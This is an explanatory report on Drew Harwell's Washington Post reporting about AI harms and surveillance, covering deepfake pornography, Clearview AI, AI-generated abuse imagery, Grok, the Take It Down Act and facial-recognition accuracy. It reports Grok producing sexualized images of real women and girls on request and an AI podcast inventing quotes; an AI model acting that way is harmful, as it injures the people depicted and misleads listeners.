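# Recurring themes in Drew Harwell's journalism on AI harms and surveillance

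## Drew Harwell's beat and how he reports on AI

Drew Harwell is a technology reporter who has covered artificial intelligence for The Washington Post since about the start of 2018. Much of his AI reporting concerns people who never chose to use the system that affected them, such as women whose faces strangers put into pornography, drivers whose license photographs police search, and job applicants whose video interviews a computer scores. He also reports on the companies that sell these systems to police, employers and other customers, and on what the law allows those companies to do.

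### Career

Harwell came to the Post in 2014 from the Tampa Bay Times, a Florida newspaper with a tradition of narrative features. He began as a general-assignment reporter on the financial desk and wrote about subjects including sexual harassment, discrimination in Hollywood, the fake engine noise that helps sell trucks, and economic inequality at Disney World. From early 2016 he helped cover Donald Trump's business, family and presidency. Some of his later interests were already visible. In February 2017 he discussed on public radio a case in which hundreds of former employees accused Sterling Jewelers of sexual harassment and sex discrimination. WNYC's *Drew Harwell* lists that appearance beside later ones on home cameras and TikTok.

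Harwell's AI beat dates from December 2017. Roush (2017), in *Washington Post taps Harwell to cover AI and big data*, published the memo in which two business editors, David Cho and Zachary Goldfarb, announced it. They expected him to report on how companies' race to collect faces, voices and body sizes would change privacy, and on the "hidden biases" of algorithms that sort winners from losers. They also wanted stories about fashion, food, entertainment and childhood. Privacy and bias were part of the assignment from the start, so their recurrence in his later articles partly reflects what his editors asked for.

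By early 2024, Harwell had spent six years on the beat. The most recent dated description of him as a Post technology reporter is from February 11, 2026, when the radio host Krys Boyd interviewed him about funeral homes that use AI to write obituaries, according to Metacast's *A.I. is writing obits now* (2026). A week earlier, the Post had laid off a third of its staff, Bauder (2026) reported for The Associated Press. The newspaper had already shrunk by more than 400 people in three years, according to the staff union's statement in Washingtonian's *The Washington Post laid off one third of its staff* (2026).

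His honors include recognition from the Gerald Loeb Awards in 2024 and being a finalist for the Livingston Award in 2022. Poynter's undated biography, *Drew Harwell*, also credits him with sharing a 2021 George Polk Award with an international team of reporters. Lawfare's *Drew Harwell* mentions the same prize, but neither biography names the investigation. It was almost certainly the Pegasus Project, which was about surveillance rather than AI. The Post, The Guardian US and the Paris-based network Forbidden Stories shared the Polk for technology reporting for that project, according to the University of Maryland's Philip Merrill College of Journalism. Forbidden Stories (2022) coordinated 80 journalists from 16 outlets to show how governments used spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group to break into the phones of journalists, activists and politicians.

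### How he builds a story

Harwell's longer AI stories tend to share the same elements. They often draw on a document the public has not seen. He based a 2019 story about searches of driver's license photos on government records that Georgetown Law researchers had obtained, and a 2022 story about the facial recognition company Clearview AI on the company's presentation to investors. He also looks for someone the system has affected, includes outside researchers' assessments of the technology and the vendor's or agency's reply, and explains which laws apply, if any.

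These materials support different kinds of claims. A document can show that a practice exists, and sometimes how large it is, but seldom what happened to anyone as a result. An interview can show that, but only for one person, who may not be typical. Researchers can judge whether a product's method is plausible, though often without the vendor's data. The vendor has that data but also has a commercial reason to describe its product favorably, so an accuracy figure that appears only in the company's reply is weaker evidence than one from an outside test.

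Harwell took the same approach to a less familiar kind of surveillance in a December 2019 article, which appears on NDTV's archive page *Drew Harwell The Washington Post*. The article described how colleges used short-range phone sensors and campus Wi-Fi to track the locations of hundreds of thousands of students. It opened in a lecture hall at Syracuse University, where Bluetooth beacons connected to students' phones and an app recorded who had skipped class. Harwell quoted a professor who approved of the effect on attendance, students who disliked being tracked, the founder of the company behind the app, and academics who worried about privacy.

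He has described the personal side of this work most fully in a 2025 interview with Nieman Storyboard, a publication on narrative journalism. The interview was about his profile of Emilycc, a Texas woman who had broadcast her life on the streaming site Twitch 24 hours a day for three years. His account of his method is general, though the profile was not about AI. He tells subjects in advance how the reporting will go and acknowledges that it is strange to have someone nearby taking notes. Before publication, he holds fact-checking and "no surprises" calls, in which he tells them what the article will contain. He also stresses being there in person and collecting physical details, down to the name of the dog and the color of the car.

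Emilycc's audience watched Harwell's interviews with her live and criticized his questions as he asked them. At one point she left the room and the camera stayed on him for about 30 seconds. He felt his face get warm, and said afterward that the moment had helped him understand her life.

Harwell told Nieman Storyboard that most of his stories run to about 25 column inches, which is roughly 1,000 words. That leaves less room than a 4,000-word feature would for a second affected person or a long technical objection.

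### What belongs to the reporter and what belongs to his sources

News articles in the Post do not normally end with the reporter's opinion, so readers have to infer Harwell's themes from his choices. He and his editors decide which system to cover, whose experience to open with, which experts to call and how much space to give the company's response. Similar choices that recur over several years and across unrelated technologies amount to a theme.

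Most of the judgments in Harwell's articles come from people he quotes. In his 2019 story on HireVue, a company that sold software for scoring video interviews, for example, an academic condemns the practice. Harwell's decisions to write about HireVue, seek out critics and print what they told him are evidence of what he considers important. They are much weaker evidence that he agrees with every critic he quotes, especially as he also quotes the vendors.

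Some of Emilycc's viewers accepted the facts in Harwell's profile of her but disputed its framing. They found the article more depressing than it needed to be because, in their view, she was fine and spent her days playing video games. Harwell thought the story was bleak "in a way" and read it as partly about loneliness in American culture. Emilycc read the article aloud on her stream and acknowledged some of the isolation it described.

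News stories usually cover a technology's harms rather than its uneventful use, so the number of articles about failures does not show how often it fails. Coverage also depends on which documents reporters can get. Public-records laws apply to police departments and state agencies, but generally not to private companies. A reporter can request a police department's contract for facial recognition, while an employer's use of similar software may stay hidden until someone leaks a file or a vendor talks. Government surveillance may therefore get more coverage than its share of the harm would justify.

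AI is only part of Harwell's beat. The articles mentioned in the 2025 interview include pieces on TikTok's chief executive, investors in Trump's social media company, buyers of Trump's cryptocurrency, and people who stormed the Capitol and later sold merchandise.

### What he has said in his own voice

Harwell has spoken directly about AI on a few occasions, most usefully in late February 2024 before the advisory board of the Poynter Institute, a nonprofit journalism school. Poynter (2024) wrote up the appearance together with a separate interview. "I say it's like a karaoke machine," he told the audience, adding that people could use AI for good or evil.

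He was more critical of the companies. He said the AI firms "have just done what they thought was right" by taking everything off the internet, putting it in a database and starting to tinker, which they believed was legal. He thought some of the trouble over plagiarism and inaccuracy arose because the technology industry had largely policed itself, and he called for a clearer framework of what is acceptable. That was the closest he came to a policy position, and his reporting also covers the material companies collect and the lack of rules about it.

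Harwell urged other journalists to try AI tools themselves. He said fake audio, video and images had become so lifelike that people could no longer trust their eyes, and that reporters who had used the software were better placed to notice its flaws, or "seams". He experiments with AI but does not use it to report or write. He said it cannot knock on doors and its prose tends toward boilerplate. He did see uses for it in journalism, including translation, automatic podcast transcripts, the Post's use of machine learning to test headlines, and a New York Times team's work with an AI company to trace the path of a Chinese balloon.

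Harwell argued that stories about Twitch streamers and models on OnlyFans, a subscription site known for sexual content, are labor stories because many of these people work long hours without insurance or sick days. "You should care about these people, whether you agree with them or not," he said. This view helps explain his interest in people whom other reporters treat as jokes.

All of these remarks concern either the working life of journalists or near-term harms, the injuries that AI systems already in use cause to identifiable people. None is about long-term AI risk, the danger that much more capable systems escape human control or cause a catastrophe.

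### The Post's ties to companies he covers

Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, has owned the Post since 2013. Amazon makes Ring doorbell cameras and has sold facial recognition software to police, so Bezos's fortune depends partly on products that Harwell covers. In February 2020, Harwell discussed on WNYC how cameras such as Ring and Google's Nest were changing the way people think about privacy. Critical coverage of Amazon is good evidence that he was free to report on the subject, though it doesn't rule out subtler effects, such as stories that nobody proposed.

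The Post also has a business relationship with OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The two announced a partnership in April 2025 that lets ChatGPT show summaries, quotations and links from Post articles when users ask about the news.

The newspaper also makes its own AI products. In December 2025 it was offering app users personalized, AI-generated podcasts. Post staff complained of errors, including invented or misattributed quotes, according to OPB's *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI* (2025), and the Post advised listeners in an app note to check the podcast against its source material. The Post therefore has a commercial interest in public acceptance of AI, even as its reporters investigate the technology's failures.

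Elon Musk, who later founded the AI company xAI, suspended Harwell and several other journalists from Twitter in December 2022. Musk accused them of "doxxing", or publishing private information about where someone is. Harwell had reported on an account that tracked Musk's private jet using public data. He told Poynter that he had learned from Musk's takeover of the site not to rely on social media for readers, which is one reason he started a newsletter.

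### Basic terms

A **deepfake** is a realistic fake image, video or recording of a person made with machine learning, which trains software on examples. In a typical case from Harwell's 2018 story on deepfakes, the maker puts a woman's face onto the body of a performer in a pornographic video.

**Scraping** means using software to copy large amounts of material from websites. A company might run a program that visits millions of public social media pages and saves every photo it finds, as Clearview AI did to build its database of faces.

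**Facial recognition** software estimates whether two pictures show the same person. It locates the face in each picture and computes a list of numbers that should be similar for any two pictures of the same person. It then scores how similar the two lists are and reports a match if the score is above a threshold the operator sets. Raising the threshold reduces false matches between strangers who look alike but causes the program to miss more genuine matches.

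Facial recognition software can do two different jobs. **One-to-one matching** checks whether two photographs show the same person, as when a phone compares its user's face with a stored one before unlocking. **One-to-many search** compares one photograph with a database to find likely matches, as when police have a picture of an unknown suspect.

The ICE Task Force Module, a mobile app for local police working on behalf of the federal immigration agency, is a current example of one-to-many search. An officer scans the face of someone they have stopped, and the app compares it with more than 250 million government entries, according to Michigan Public's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026).

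A **false match**, or false positive, happens when the software treats two different people as the same person. A stranger's face might unlock a phone, or a search for a shoplifter might return the license photo of someone who was never in the shop.

This happens far more often when the database is large. Suppose a program wrongly matches two strangers once in every million comparisons. The expected number of false matches in a search is that error rate times the number of strangers' photographs in the database. When a stranger tries to unlock a phone, the program makes only one comparison, so the chance of an error is one in a million. Searching a database of 250 million photographs at the same threshold would produce about 250 false matches.

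The one-in-a-million rate is only an illustration, and police systems often limit the problem by returning a short list of the closest faces for a human to review. But if the person police are looking for isn't in the database, every face on the list belongs to someone else. A police department therefore can't judge how reliable its searches will be from a vendor's accuracy figure for one-to-one matching.

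## Photographs used without consent: sexual deepfakes and scraped faces

Harwell has reported on two ways that photographs people put online for friends, relatives or customers were used without the consent of those pictured. In December 2018 he wrote about men who gathered pictures of women they knew or admired and had the women's faces put into pornography. In February 2022 he wrote about Clearview AI, which had copied more than 10 billion pictures of faces from the web and sold searches of them to police.

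### A deepfake made to order

Harwell's 2018 story also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer, as *Fake-porn videos are being weaponized to harass and humiliate women*. It opens with a woman in her 40s whose face someone had placed on the body of a pornographic actress. A member of a deepfake forum had requested the video. He supplied 491 photographs of her face, many from her Facebook account, and offered to pay. Other members delivered the video in two days. Several people who made such videos on request said the usual price was about $20.

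The Post identified the woman by running the portraits through a reverse-image search. She spoke anonymously because she feared for her marriage and career. "I feel violated," she said, and she worried whether coworkers and relatives would believe the video was fake. She wanted to sue, but the requester ignored messages and his account disappeared. The video had drawn just over 400 views, compared with 1.5 million for one fake of the actress Scarlett Johansson, but for a private person, most of the harm can come from a few viewers who know her.

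Rana Ayyub, an investigative journalist in India, learned in April 2018 that a fake sex video of her was spreading on Facebook, Twitter and WhatsApp. Some people posted it with rape threats or her home address. She vomited when she saw it, cried for days and went to the hospital with anxiety. She said the police would not take her report and officers smiled while the video played. Ayyub had put up with online harassment for years, but she found the video more intimidating than a physical threat.

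Fakes of men at the time were mostly jokes, such as the actor Nicolas Cage's face on Donald Trump. Harwell claimed that women bore most of the harm, and he supported this with examples and interviews rather than a count. A 2023 analysis by the cybersecurity company Security Hero later found that 98 percent of deepfake videos online were pornographic and that 99 percent of those showed women.

Harwell also interviewed people who made and hosted the videos. The owner of one site with more than 20,000 visitors a day argued that celebrities were fair game because they were famous and had so many public pictures. A 26-year-old creator said he turned down requests for fakes of private individuals because a video could spread through a school or workplace and scar someone's life.

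The article's account of the technology is only partly right for the tools of 2018. Harwell described two opposing groups of algorithms that improve by competing. Ian Goodfellow and his colleagues introduced this design, called a generative adversarial network, in 2014. One program produces fakes and another tries to detect them. The face-swapping programs that hobbyists shared in 2018 mostly relied on autoencoders instead. An autoencoder learns to reduce a picture of a face to a compact description, including its expression and angle, and then to redraw the face from that description. To swap faces, the program redraws one person's expression with another person's features. Some versions added a competing network to sharpen the result. The mistake doesn't weaken the story's main point that amateurs could now do what had once taken a film studio.

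These women had little legal recourse. Legal experts told Harwell that the First Amendment might protect deepfakes as new creations based on public photographs, although a fake might also count as defamation, identity theft or fraud. No court had settled the question. California prosecutors had turned to identity theft law in 2016, charging a man with 11 counts for allegedly putting his ex-wife into pornographic images. Danielle Citron, a law professor at the University of Maryland, wanted a broader criminal statute covering invasions of sexual privacy.

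Even victims with strong legal claims struggled to sue, because the makers were usually anonymous. Google had begun letting people ask it to block search results that falsely showed them nude, but the videos stayed online. Reddit and Pornhub banned deepfakes that year, and other sites soon took their place. Hany Farid, an expert on manipulated images, wanted technology companies to slow down before releasing such tools. Google replied that restricting its AI software could hold back developers who used it well.

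### Clearview's plan to identify almost everyone

A Clearview customer uploads a photo of an unknown person and gets back other photos of what appears to be the same face, with links to the pages they came from. Those pages may reveal the person's name, friends, politics or religion. Older facial recognition companies mostly sold software for searching photos their clients already held, such as mug shots or the driver's license photos that federal agents have searched.

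Harwell's *Facial recognition firm Clearview AI tells investors it's seeking massive expansion* (The Washington Post, 2022) was based on a 55-page presentation from December 2021 that one of its recipients gave to the newspaper. Aaron Schaffer contributed reporting. Clearview told investors that its collection had grown from 3 billion images in early 2020 to more than 10 billion and was on track to reach 100 billion within a year. At that size, the company wrote, "almost everyone in the world will be identifiable." It was seeking $50 million to help pay for the expansion.

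Clearview's target of 100 billion images within a year was implausible by its own figures. The company said it was adding 1.5 billion images a month, which would have given it about 28 billion after a year. It would have had to collect images five times as fast to reach 100 billion. Clearview was advertising more than 50 billion photographs in September 2024, according to Fortune (2024), and more than 60 billion in October 2025, according to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). The 2025 total was still far below the target, but it was about six times what the company had when Harwell wrote.

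The presentation also conflicted with Clearview's public promises. The company pledged in its online principles to work only with government agencies, but it told investors that government and defense contracts were a small fraction of its possible market and proposed selling to banks, retailers, landlords and companies that hire gig workers. Its founder, Hoan Ton-That, had written in an open letter that Clearview could set an example by not using the technology in real time, but one slide described "real-time alerts" about high-risk people. Ton-That told the Post that the principles reflected current uses and that the company would update them if those uses changed.

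Some of the commercial interest Clearview claimed was also doubtful. Its presentation displayed the logos of Airbnb, Lyft and Uber, and Ton-That said such firms had expressed interest in using the software to verify people's identities with their consent. All three companies denied any interest. Match Group, which owns Tinder, said Clearview was misusing its logo. The Post could not verify many of the presentation's other claims, and Clearview gave no details of how its planned tools would recognize people by their walk or scan fingerprints from a distance.

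Clearview's main legal defense is that the First Amendment protects its collection of public photographs. It also argues that the database solves crimes. Ton-That said that any photograph in it might save a life or clear an innocent person, and the company cited its help in identifying people accused of rioting at the US Capitol. Such cases can show that the database is useful to investigators, but they don't address the objection from Angelene Falk, then Australia's privacy commissioner, that only a fraction of the people in it would ever be connected to a criminal investigation.

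### How the cases against Clearview have ended

Clearview suffered its most concrete legal defeat in the United States in May 2022, three months after Harwell's article, when it settled a case with the American Civil Liberties Union. The settlement permanently barred it from giving private parties access to its database except in compliance with the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires companies to get consent before collecting facial data. Clearview also had to let Illinois residents opt out. Judge Hamilton (2026) wrote in *In re Clearview AI*, a federal appeals court opinion, that since then, if not earlier, the company's only customers have been government agencies and their contractors. The settlement blocked much of the commercial expansion that Clearview had described to investors but left its police business intact.

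A separate nationwide class action has produced no money for its members. Clearview couldn't afford a large payment, so the lawyers negotiated the equivalent of a 23 percent stake in the company. Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman approved the deal in March 2025 and estimated its value at more than $50 million, according to The Record's *Clearview AI settles class-action privacy lawsuit worth an estimated $50 million*. Illinois residents would have received ten shares of the settlement each, residents of California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else one.

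The appeals court threw out the approval on July 13, 2026, because nobody representing the people with one share had agreed to that split. The judges did not object in principle to payment in equity, or to a settlement that let Clearview keep operating as before. They described the nationwide claim as speculative, partly because Clearview had taken photographs that were already public. The case went back to the lower court.

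Regulators in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands fined Clearview a total of nearly 100 million euros, including a Dutch fine of 30.5 million euros in September 2024. Clearview had paid none of it by April 2025, according to a joint investigation by the Greek newsroom Solomon (2025) and Italy's IrpiMedia. In October 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers in Austria. Executives could face jail, which might worry them more than fines that regulators have struggled to collect from an American company.

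Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner, fined Clearview more than 7.5 million pounds in May 2022. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the regulator had no jurisdiction, but a higher tribunal partly reversed that ruling in October 2025. The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge from October 19 to 21, 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*).

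British privacy law can apply to a foreign company if its processing of personal data relates to monitoring the behavior of people in Britain. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that Clearview argues its technology does not monitor behavior and that an order to delete data could end its business. The company also argues that the law does not cover services it provides to foreign states. Privacy International, a charity supporting the regulator, replied that only governments can claim such an exemption, not the private companies they hire. There appears to be no judgment yet.

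### Children's photographs and AI image generators

By 2023, AI could make images from a written description. That June, Harwell (2023) reported in *AI-generated child sex images spawn new nightmare for the web* that forums on the dark web, which ordinary browsers cannot reach, contained thousands of AI-made images of child sexual abuse. Companies had trained the leading image generators on billions of pictures from the internet. Many of these pictures showed real children and came from photo sites and personal blogs, so family photographs had again been used in ways the families never chose.

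Harwell focused on the consequences for investigators. The main system for blocking abuse images recognizes files that authorities have already identified, so it can miss new ones. Police must also spend time working out whether a child in a picture is real and needs rescue. Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, said it banned such material, helped police and had removed explicit pictures from its training data. Its rules were hard to enforce because anyone could download the software and run it privately.

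Justice Department officials told Harwell that AI-generated child sexual abuse images were illegal even when the child was not real, but they could not name a case in which anyone had been charged with making one. By October 2024, prosecutors had brought several such cases, as Richer (2024) reported for The Associated Press in *AI-generated child sexual abuse images are spreading*. One involved a child psychiatrist who had altered a first-day-of-school photograph from Facebook to make a group of girls appear nude.

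The volume continued to grow. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British nonprofit that finds and reports abuse material, confirmed 2,978 AI-made images that broke UK law, according to its *‘Worst nightmares’ come true*. The group later identified 1,286 AI-made abuse videos in the first half of 2025, up from two in the same period of 2024, The New York Times reported in *A.I.-Generated images of child sexual abuse are flooding the internet* (2025). These counts also depend on where and how hard the analysts looked.

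### Sora and the limits of opting in

OpenAI tried to build consent into Sora, a social app of AI-generated video that it released on September 30, 2025. Users could upload a short video of their face and decide whether only they, their friends or everyone could put it into new clips. They could also delete clips of themselves. In tests for The Washington Post's *Everything is fake on Silicon Valley’s hottest new social network*, the app still produced fake footage of John F. Kennedy and videos of real people dressed as Nazi generals. The Inquirer's reprint has no byline, so the tests are best credited to the Post.

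The YouTuber Justine Ezarik's experience exposed a weakness in this kind of consent, because she had agreed to appear in strangers' videos without knowing what they would show. She let anyone use her face and asked people not to abuse it. Users soon put her into all kinds of scenes, and one account posted sexually suggestive clips. The account later disappeared, and Ezarik said she monitored the app to delete anything that crossed a line.

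OpenAI told the Post that it banned impersonation and had added safeguards against nudity and graphic violence in videos of real people. Downloaded clips carried a moving watermark, according to GBH's *Kiss reality goodbye* (2025). The watermark helps viewers recognize a fake but doesn't stop anyone from making a degrading one. 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails* reported that, about a week after the launch, users were complaining that Sora refused many of their requests.

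### Grok and the undressing of women on X

In late December 2025, xAI made it easy for X users to edit photographs with its chatbot, Grok. People began asking it to replace women's clothes with bikinis or lingerie, and Grok posted the results publicly. Harwell's colleagues covered this for the Post. Hunter's *X users tell Grok to undress women and girls in photos* reported in January 2026 on Ashley St. Clair, an influencer and the mother of one of Elon Musk's children. Users had generated sexual images of her, including one from a photograph taken when she was 14. X deleted some of the posts she flagged and told her others broke no rules.

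Estimates of the scale vary widely:

| Who counted | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Copyleaks, a deepfake detection company | One point around the turn of the year | About one nonconsensual sexual image a minute |
| Genevieve Oh, a researcher | January 5 to 6, 2026 | About 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour |
| The New York Times | December 31 to January 8 | At least 1.8 million sexualized images of women |
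| Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit | December 29 to January 8 | 3 million sexualized images, including 23,000 that appeared to show children |

Oh's figure, which Futurism published in a timeline of the affair, is more than a hundred times the Copyleaks rate. The two figures do not directly contradict each other, because use was rising quickly and the groups counted different things. The New York Times (2026) put Grok's total output at 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine. Even its lower estimate for sexualized images of women works out to about 200,000 a day.

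Earlier deepfakes circulated mainly on specialist forums and pornography sites. Grok let people create, publish and spread them on a single mainstream platform, which could make such abuse seem normal, according to an analysis in Lawfare. The victim might also see the fake image beneath her own photograph.

Musk warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, and later said he knew of no naked images of minors that it had generated. But *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a February 2026 Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reported that X's safety teams had repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. Former employees also said that xAI's AI safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. Grok's average daily downloads were 72 percent higher from January 1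 to 19 than in the same part of December.

X limited image generation to paying users on January 8 and later announced that it would block revealing edits of real people in places where such edits were illegal. The Post found that Americans could still make them in the separate Grok app. Pfefferkorn (2026) writes in *There's One Easy Solution to the A.I. Porn Problem* that regulators in California, Britain and the European Union opened investigations, and that Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Mike Masnick (2026) reported on the technology site Techdirt that by July, police had arrested several people for using Grok to make child abuse material, and xAI was defending lawsuits from victims and suing a user.

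### The Take It Down Act

By then, Congress had filled part of the gap that Harwell described in 2018. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish sexual images of a real person without that person's consent, whether the images are genuine or deepfakes. Offenders face up to two years in prison for images of adults and three for images of minors.

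Since May 2026, platforms that host users' posts have also had to let people report these images, and to remove them and any known copies within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces these rules and sent warning letters to a dozen websites that month. In September it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), a guide for victims when platforms miss the deadline.

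The woman in Harwell's 2018 story would have better options under this law. She could demand that the site remove the video and report the site to the FTC if it refused, without knowing who had made the video. Prosecutors could charge the person who posted it, if they could find him. But the act doesn't criminalize merely creating a deepfake or paying someone for one, and the FTC has limited power over a site abroad. The act also would not have made the Indian police take Ayyub's report.

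Civil-liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy & Technology, objected to the removal rule. They argued that a platform with 48 hours to respond will often delete a lawful picture rather than investigate the complaint, and that the act has no effective penalty for false reports. Politicians or companies could use the rule to suppress criticism or news. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which supports victims of image-based abuse, welcomed the criminal provisions but shared the concern about removals. Supporters of the rule can reply that much of the harm occurs while an image spreads, and a slow review gives it more time to spread.

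The Grok images also raised questions about the act's definitions. Mary Anne Franks, the initiative's president, asked whether someone who prompts Grok is "distributing" the image it posts, and whether a picture of a woman wearing dental floss qualifies as intimate. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* expected the law to reduce nude deepfakes on X but doubted that it covered bikini pictures. It also criticized the law for leaving victims to find and report images instead of requiring AI companies to prevent them.

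Minnesota has tried to regulate the tools directly by banning "nudification" technology. xAI sued in July 2026 to block the law on First Amendment grounds. Masnick condemns both nudification apps and Grok's undressing of people, but he thinks xAI has a good case because the state drafted its ban far too broadly.

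## Surveillance by police and employers, and whether the systems work

In July 2019, Harwell's *FBI, ICE use driver's license photos without owners' knowledge or consent* (2019) described how federal agents were searching state driver's license photos for faces. Most adults in the United States have given a state such a photo. Researchers at Georgetown Law had obtained thousands of emails and other records through public-records requests and given them to the Post. The New York Times published its own story the same day, according to Georgetown Law's *Center on Privacy & Technology* (2019).

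### How agents searched driver's license photographs

An agent began a search with a "probe photo" of someone they wanted to identify, which they often emailed to an official at a state motor vehicle department. The official used software to find the most similar faces among the department's license photos, then sent the agent details of any possible matches. Some agents had subpoenas or court orders, but many sent only the email.

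The FBI had made more than 390,000 facial recognition searches since 2011. It had access to over 641 million photographs, and 21 states and the District of Columbia let federal agencies search their license photos. Gretta Goodwin, a director at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, explained these totals in her June 2019 testimony, *Face Recognition Technology* (Goodwin, 2019). The searches came from 153,636 probe photos, because the FBI often checked several databases for the same face. The 641 million total was a count of photographs, not people, and included mug shots and visa pictures.

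Utah's records include nearly 2,000 searches by outside agencies between 2015 and 2017, about half of them from federal agents. On one day in July 2016, the state ran 22 searches for the FBI and 15 for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), Georgetown Law reported. Across the records, investigators were looking for people accused of offenses as minor as petty theft, and sometimes for witnesses or victims. The Utah log doesn't record whether any search led to an arrest, so readers can't tell from it how many crimes the searches solved or how many innocent people they drew in.

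Harwell wrote that neither Congress nor state legislatures had authorized such a system. FBI officials said it was legal because the federal law protecting drivers' records has an exception for law enforcement. Both statements can be true, because Congress allowed states to share drivers' records with police but never voted on whether police should search every driver's face.

Vermont law banned the state's motor vehicle department from using technology that involved "biometric identifiers", but officials ran face searches anyway, including some for ICE. In 2014 one official forwarded a local police request to a colleague with the words "Can we play NCIS for this officer?", a reference to a television crime drama. Vermont stopped the searches in 2017, after the local American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) exposed them.

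Vermont, Utah and Washington also let undocumented immigrants get licenses or driving permits. Clare Garvie, who led the Georgetown research, called it "an insane breach of trust" for a state to encourage immigrants to hand over their photographs and then let ICE search them. ICE declined to explain how it used the searches.

### What the FBI's 86 percent means

The FBI said its system was 86 percent accurate. In its tests, the person being searched for was always in the database, and the software included that person in a list of 50 candidates 86 percent of the time. If the FBI ran 100 such searches and no list contained more than one picture of the right person, the software would return 5,000 photographs, of which 86 would show the right person and 4,914 would show somebody else. The 86 percent figure is therefore not the chance that a particular person on the list is the suspect. Such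 a list can still help a careful examiner, who has 50 faces to check instead of millions.

The tests were also easier than real searches. Goodwin told Congress that the FBI had used a test database of 926,000 photographs, while the real one contained about 30 million and so had many more lookalikes. The FBI had not tested the shorter lists that some users requested or measured how often the system wrongly matched someone. The Justice Department replied that the system could not produce false positives because it only generated leads. FBI specialists reviewed results from outside databases and gave an agent no more than two photographs.

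Harwell mentioned the lack of tests on shorter lists, but not that the 86 percent figure applied to the FBI's own collection, which came mostly from criminal cases. The FBI had never checked the accuracy of the state systems at the center of his story.

The FBI later satisfied the auditors, though without filling every gap. According to the updated recommendations on the web page for GAO's *FACE Recognition Technology* (2016), a research center found that the system met the FBI's detection target for lists of 2 to 50 candidates. The center did not specifically measure false matches. The FBI assessed the state systems with a survey, which is much weaker evidence than a test. Thirteen of 21 state agencies answered, and none reported concerns about accuracy.

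### How database size and group error rates combine

A larger database produces more false matches at a given threshold, and the increase is greater for groups that the software confuses more often. The table illustrates this with invented rates of one false match per 10 million comparisons between different people in group A, and one per million in group B. For simplicity, it counts only photographs of people from the same group as the person in the probe photo.

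| Photographs from the person's own group | Expected false matches, group A | Expected false matches, group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1 | 1 |
| 10 million | 1 | 10 |
| 100 million | 10 | 100 |

The chance that a search produces at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, where *f* is the false match rate and *N* is the number of photographs. With a million photographs, the chance is about 10 percent for someone in group A and 63 percent for someone in group B.

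The makeup of the database also affects how many false matches police get. Patrick Grother, who leads face recognition testing at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory, gave an example in a June 2026 lecture (Grother, 2026, *Face Recognition*). A database contains 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from another, and the smaller group's false match rate is 100 times the larger group's. If police search for 1,000 people from each group, they should expect 200 false matches in the smaller group and 8 in the larger one.

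Operators can reduce these numbers by raising the threshold, and some search programs keep the chance of a false match roughly constant as the database grows.

### The federal study of racial error rates

In December 2019, NIST published a study of demographic differences in facial-recognition accuracy that tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million photographs. Harwell's *Federal study confirms racial bias of many facial-recognition systems* (2019) reported that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people "up to 100 times" as often as white men. The gap varied with the algorithm and the kind of search.

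That figure covers false matches, and it doesn't mean a police search is 100 times as likely to pick out an innocent Black American. The clearest hundredfold gap in the study comes from one-to-one matching of good-quality photographs from immigration applications. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) reports that false match rates for these photographs were highest for people born in East Asia and in West and East Africa, and lowest for people born in Eastern Europe. On American mug shots, false match rates were highest for Native Americans and also elevated for Black and Asian people. The rate of failing to recognize the same person in two pictures varied much less between groups, usually by less than a factor of three. On mug shots, Black people had the lowest rate of that error.

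NIST also tested one-to-many search on 1.6 million FBI mug shots. False matches were more common for Black women, according to *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition Software*, an announcement posted by Price (2019).

The better algorithms failed to match photos of the same person less than 0.5 percent of the time, and the worst failed more than 10 percent of the time. A few developers, including the French company Idemia, submitted search algorithms with no detectable racial gap in false matches. Several algorithms from China had low false match rates on East Asian faces, which suggests that the choice of training photographs matters, though NIST did not test the cause. A police department could therefore avoid much of the problem by choosing its software carefully.

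The racial gap also matters less directly for searches like those in the FBI's test. If software always returns 50 faces, the race of the person in the probe photo doesn't change that number. Grother and colleagues called differences in the algorithm's false match rate "immaterial" in such cases, because the outcome depends on how well a human reviews the list. They added that people often do this poorly, and that their accuracy can depend on their own race and that of the faces they compare.

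The Security Industry Association (2020), the industry's main trade group, replied that the errors were rare, and that only four of 116 algorithms tested on mug shots had a false match rate above 1 percent for any demographic group. Error rates can differ between groups by a large ratio and still be low for all of them. But 1 percent is a very lenient standard for searching a database, because comparing one face with 1.6 million strangers at that rate would produce 16,000 false matches.

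Amazon had not submitted its software, which police were using, to NIST for testing. The company had said that the test could not easily be used on its cloud service, but Grother told Harwell that Microsoft and others had managed to submit theirs. Harwell reported this and disclosed that Amazon's founder owns the Post.

### Accuracy since 2019

Facial recognition has become much more accurate. The best system in January 2025 missed about one genuine match in 800 while wrongly matching one pair of strangers in 33,000, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a 2026 analysis of NIST's results. The best systems in 2020 missed about three times as many.

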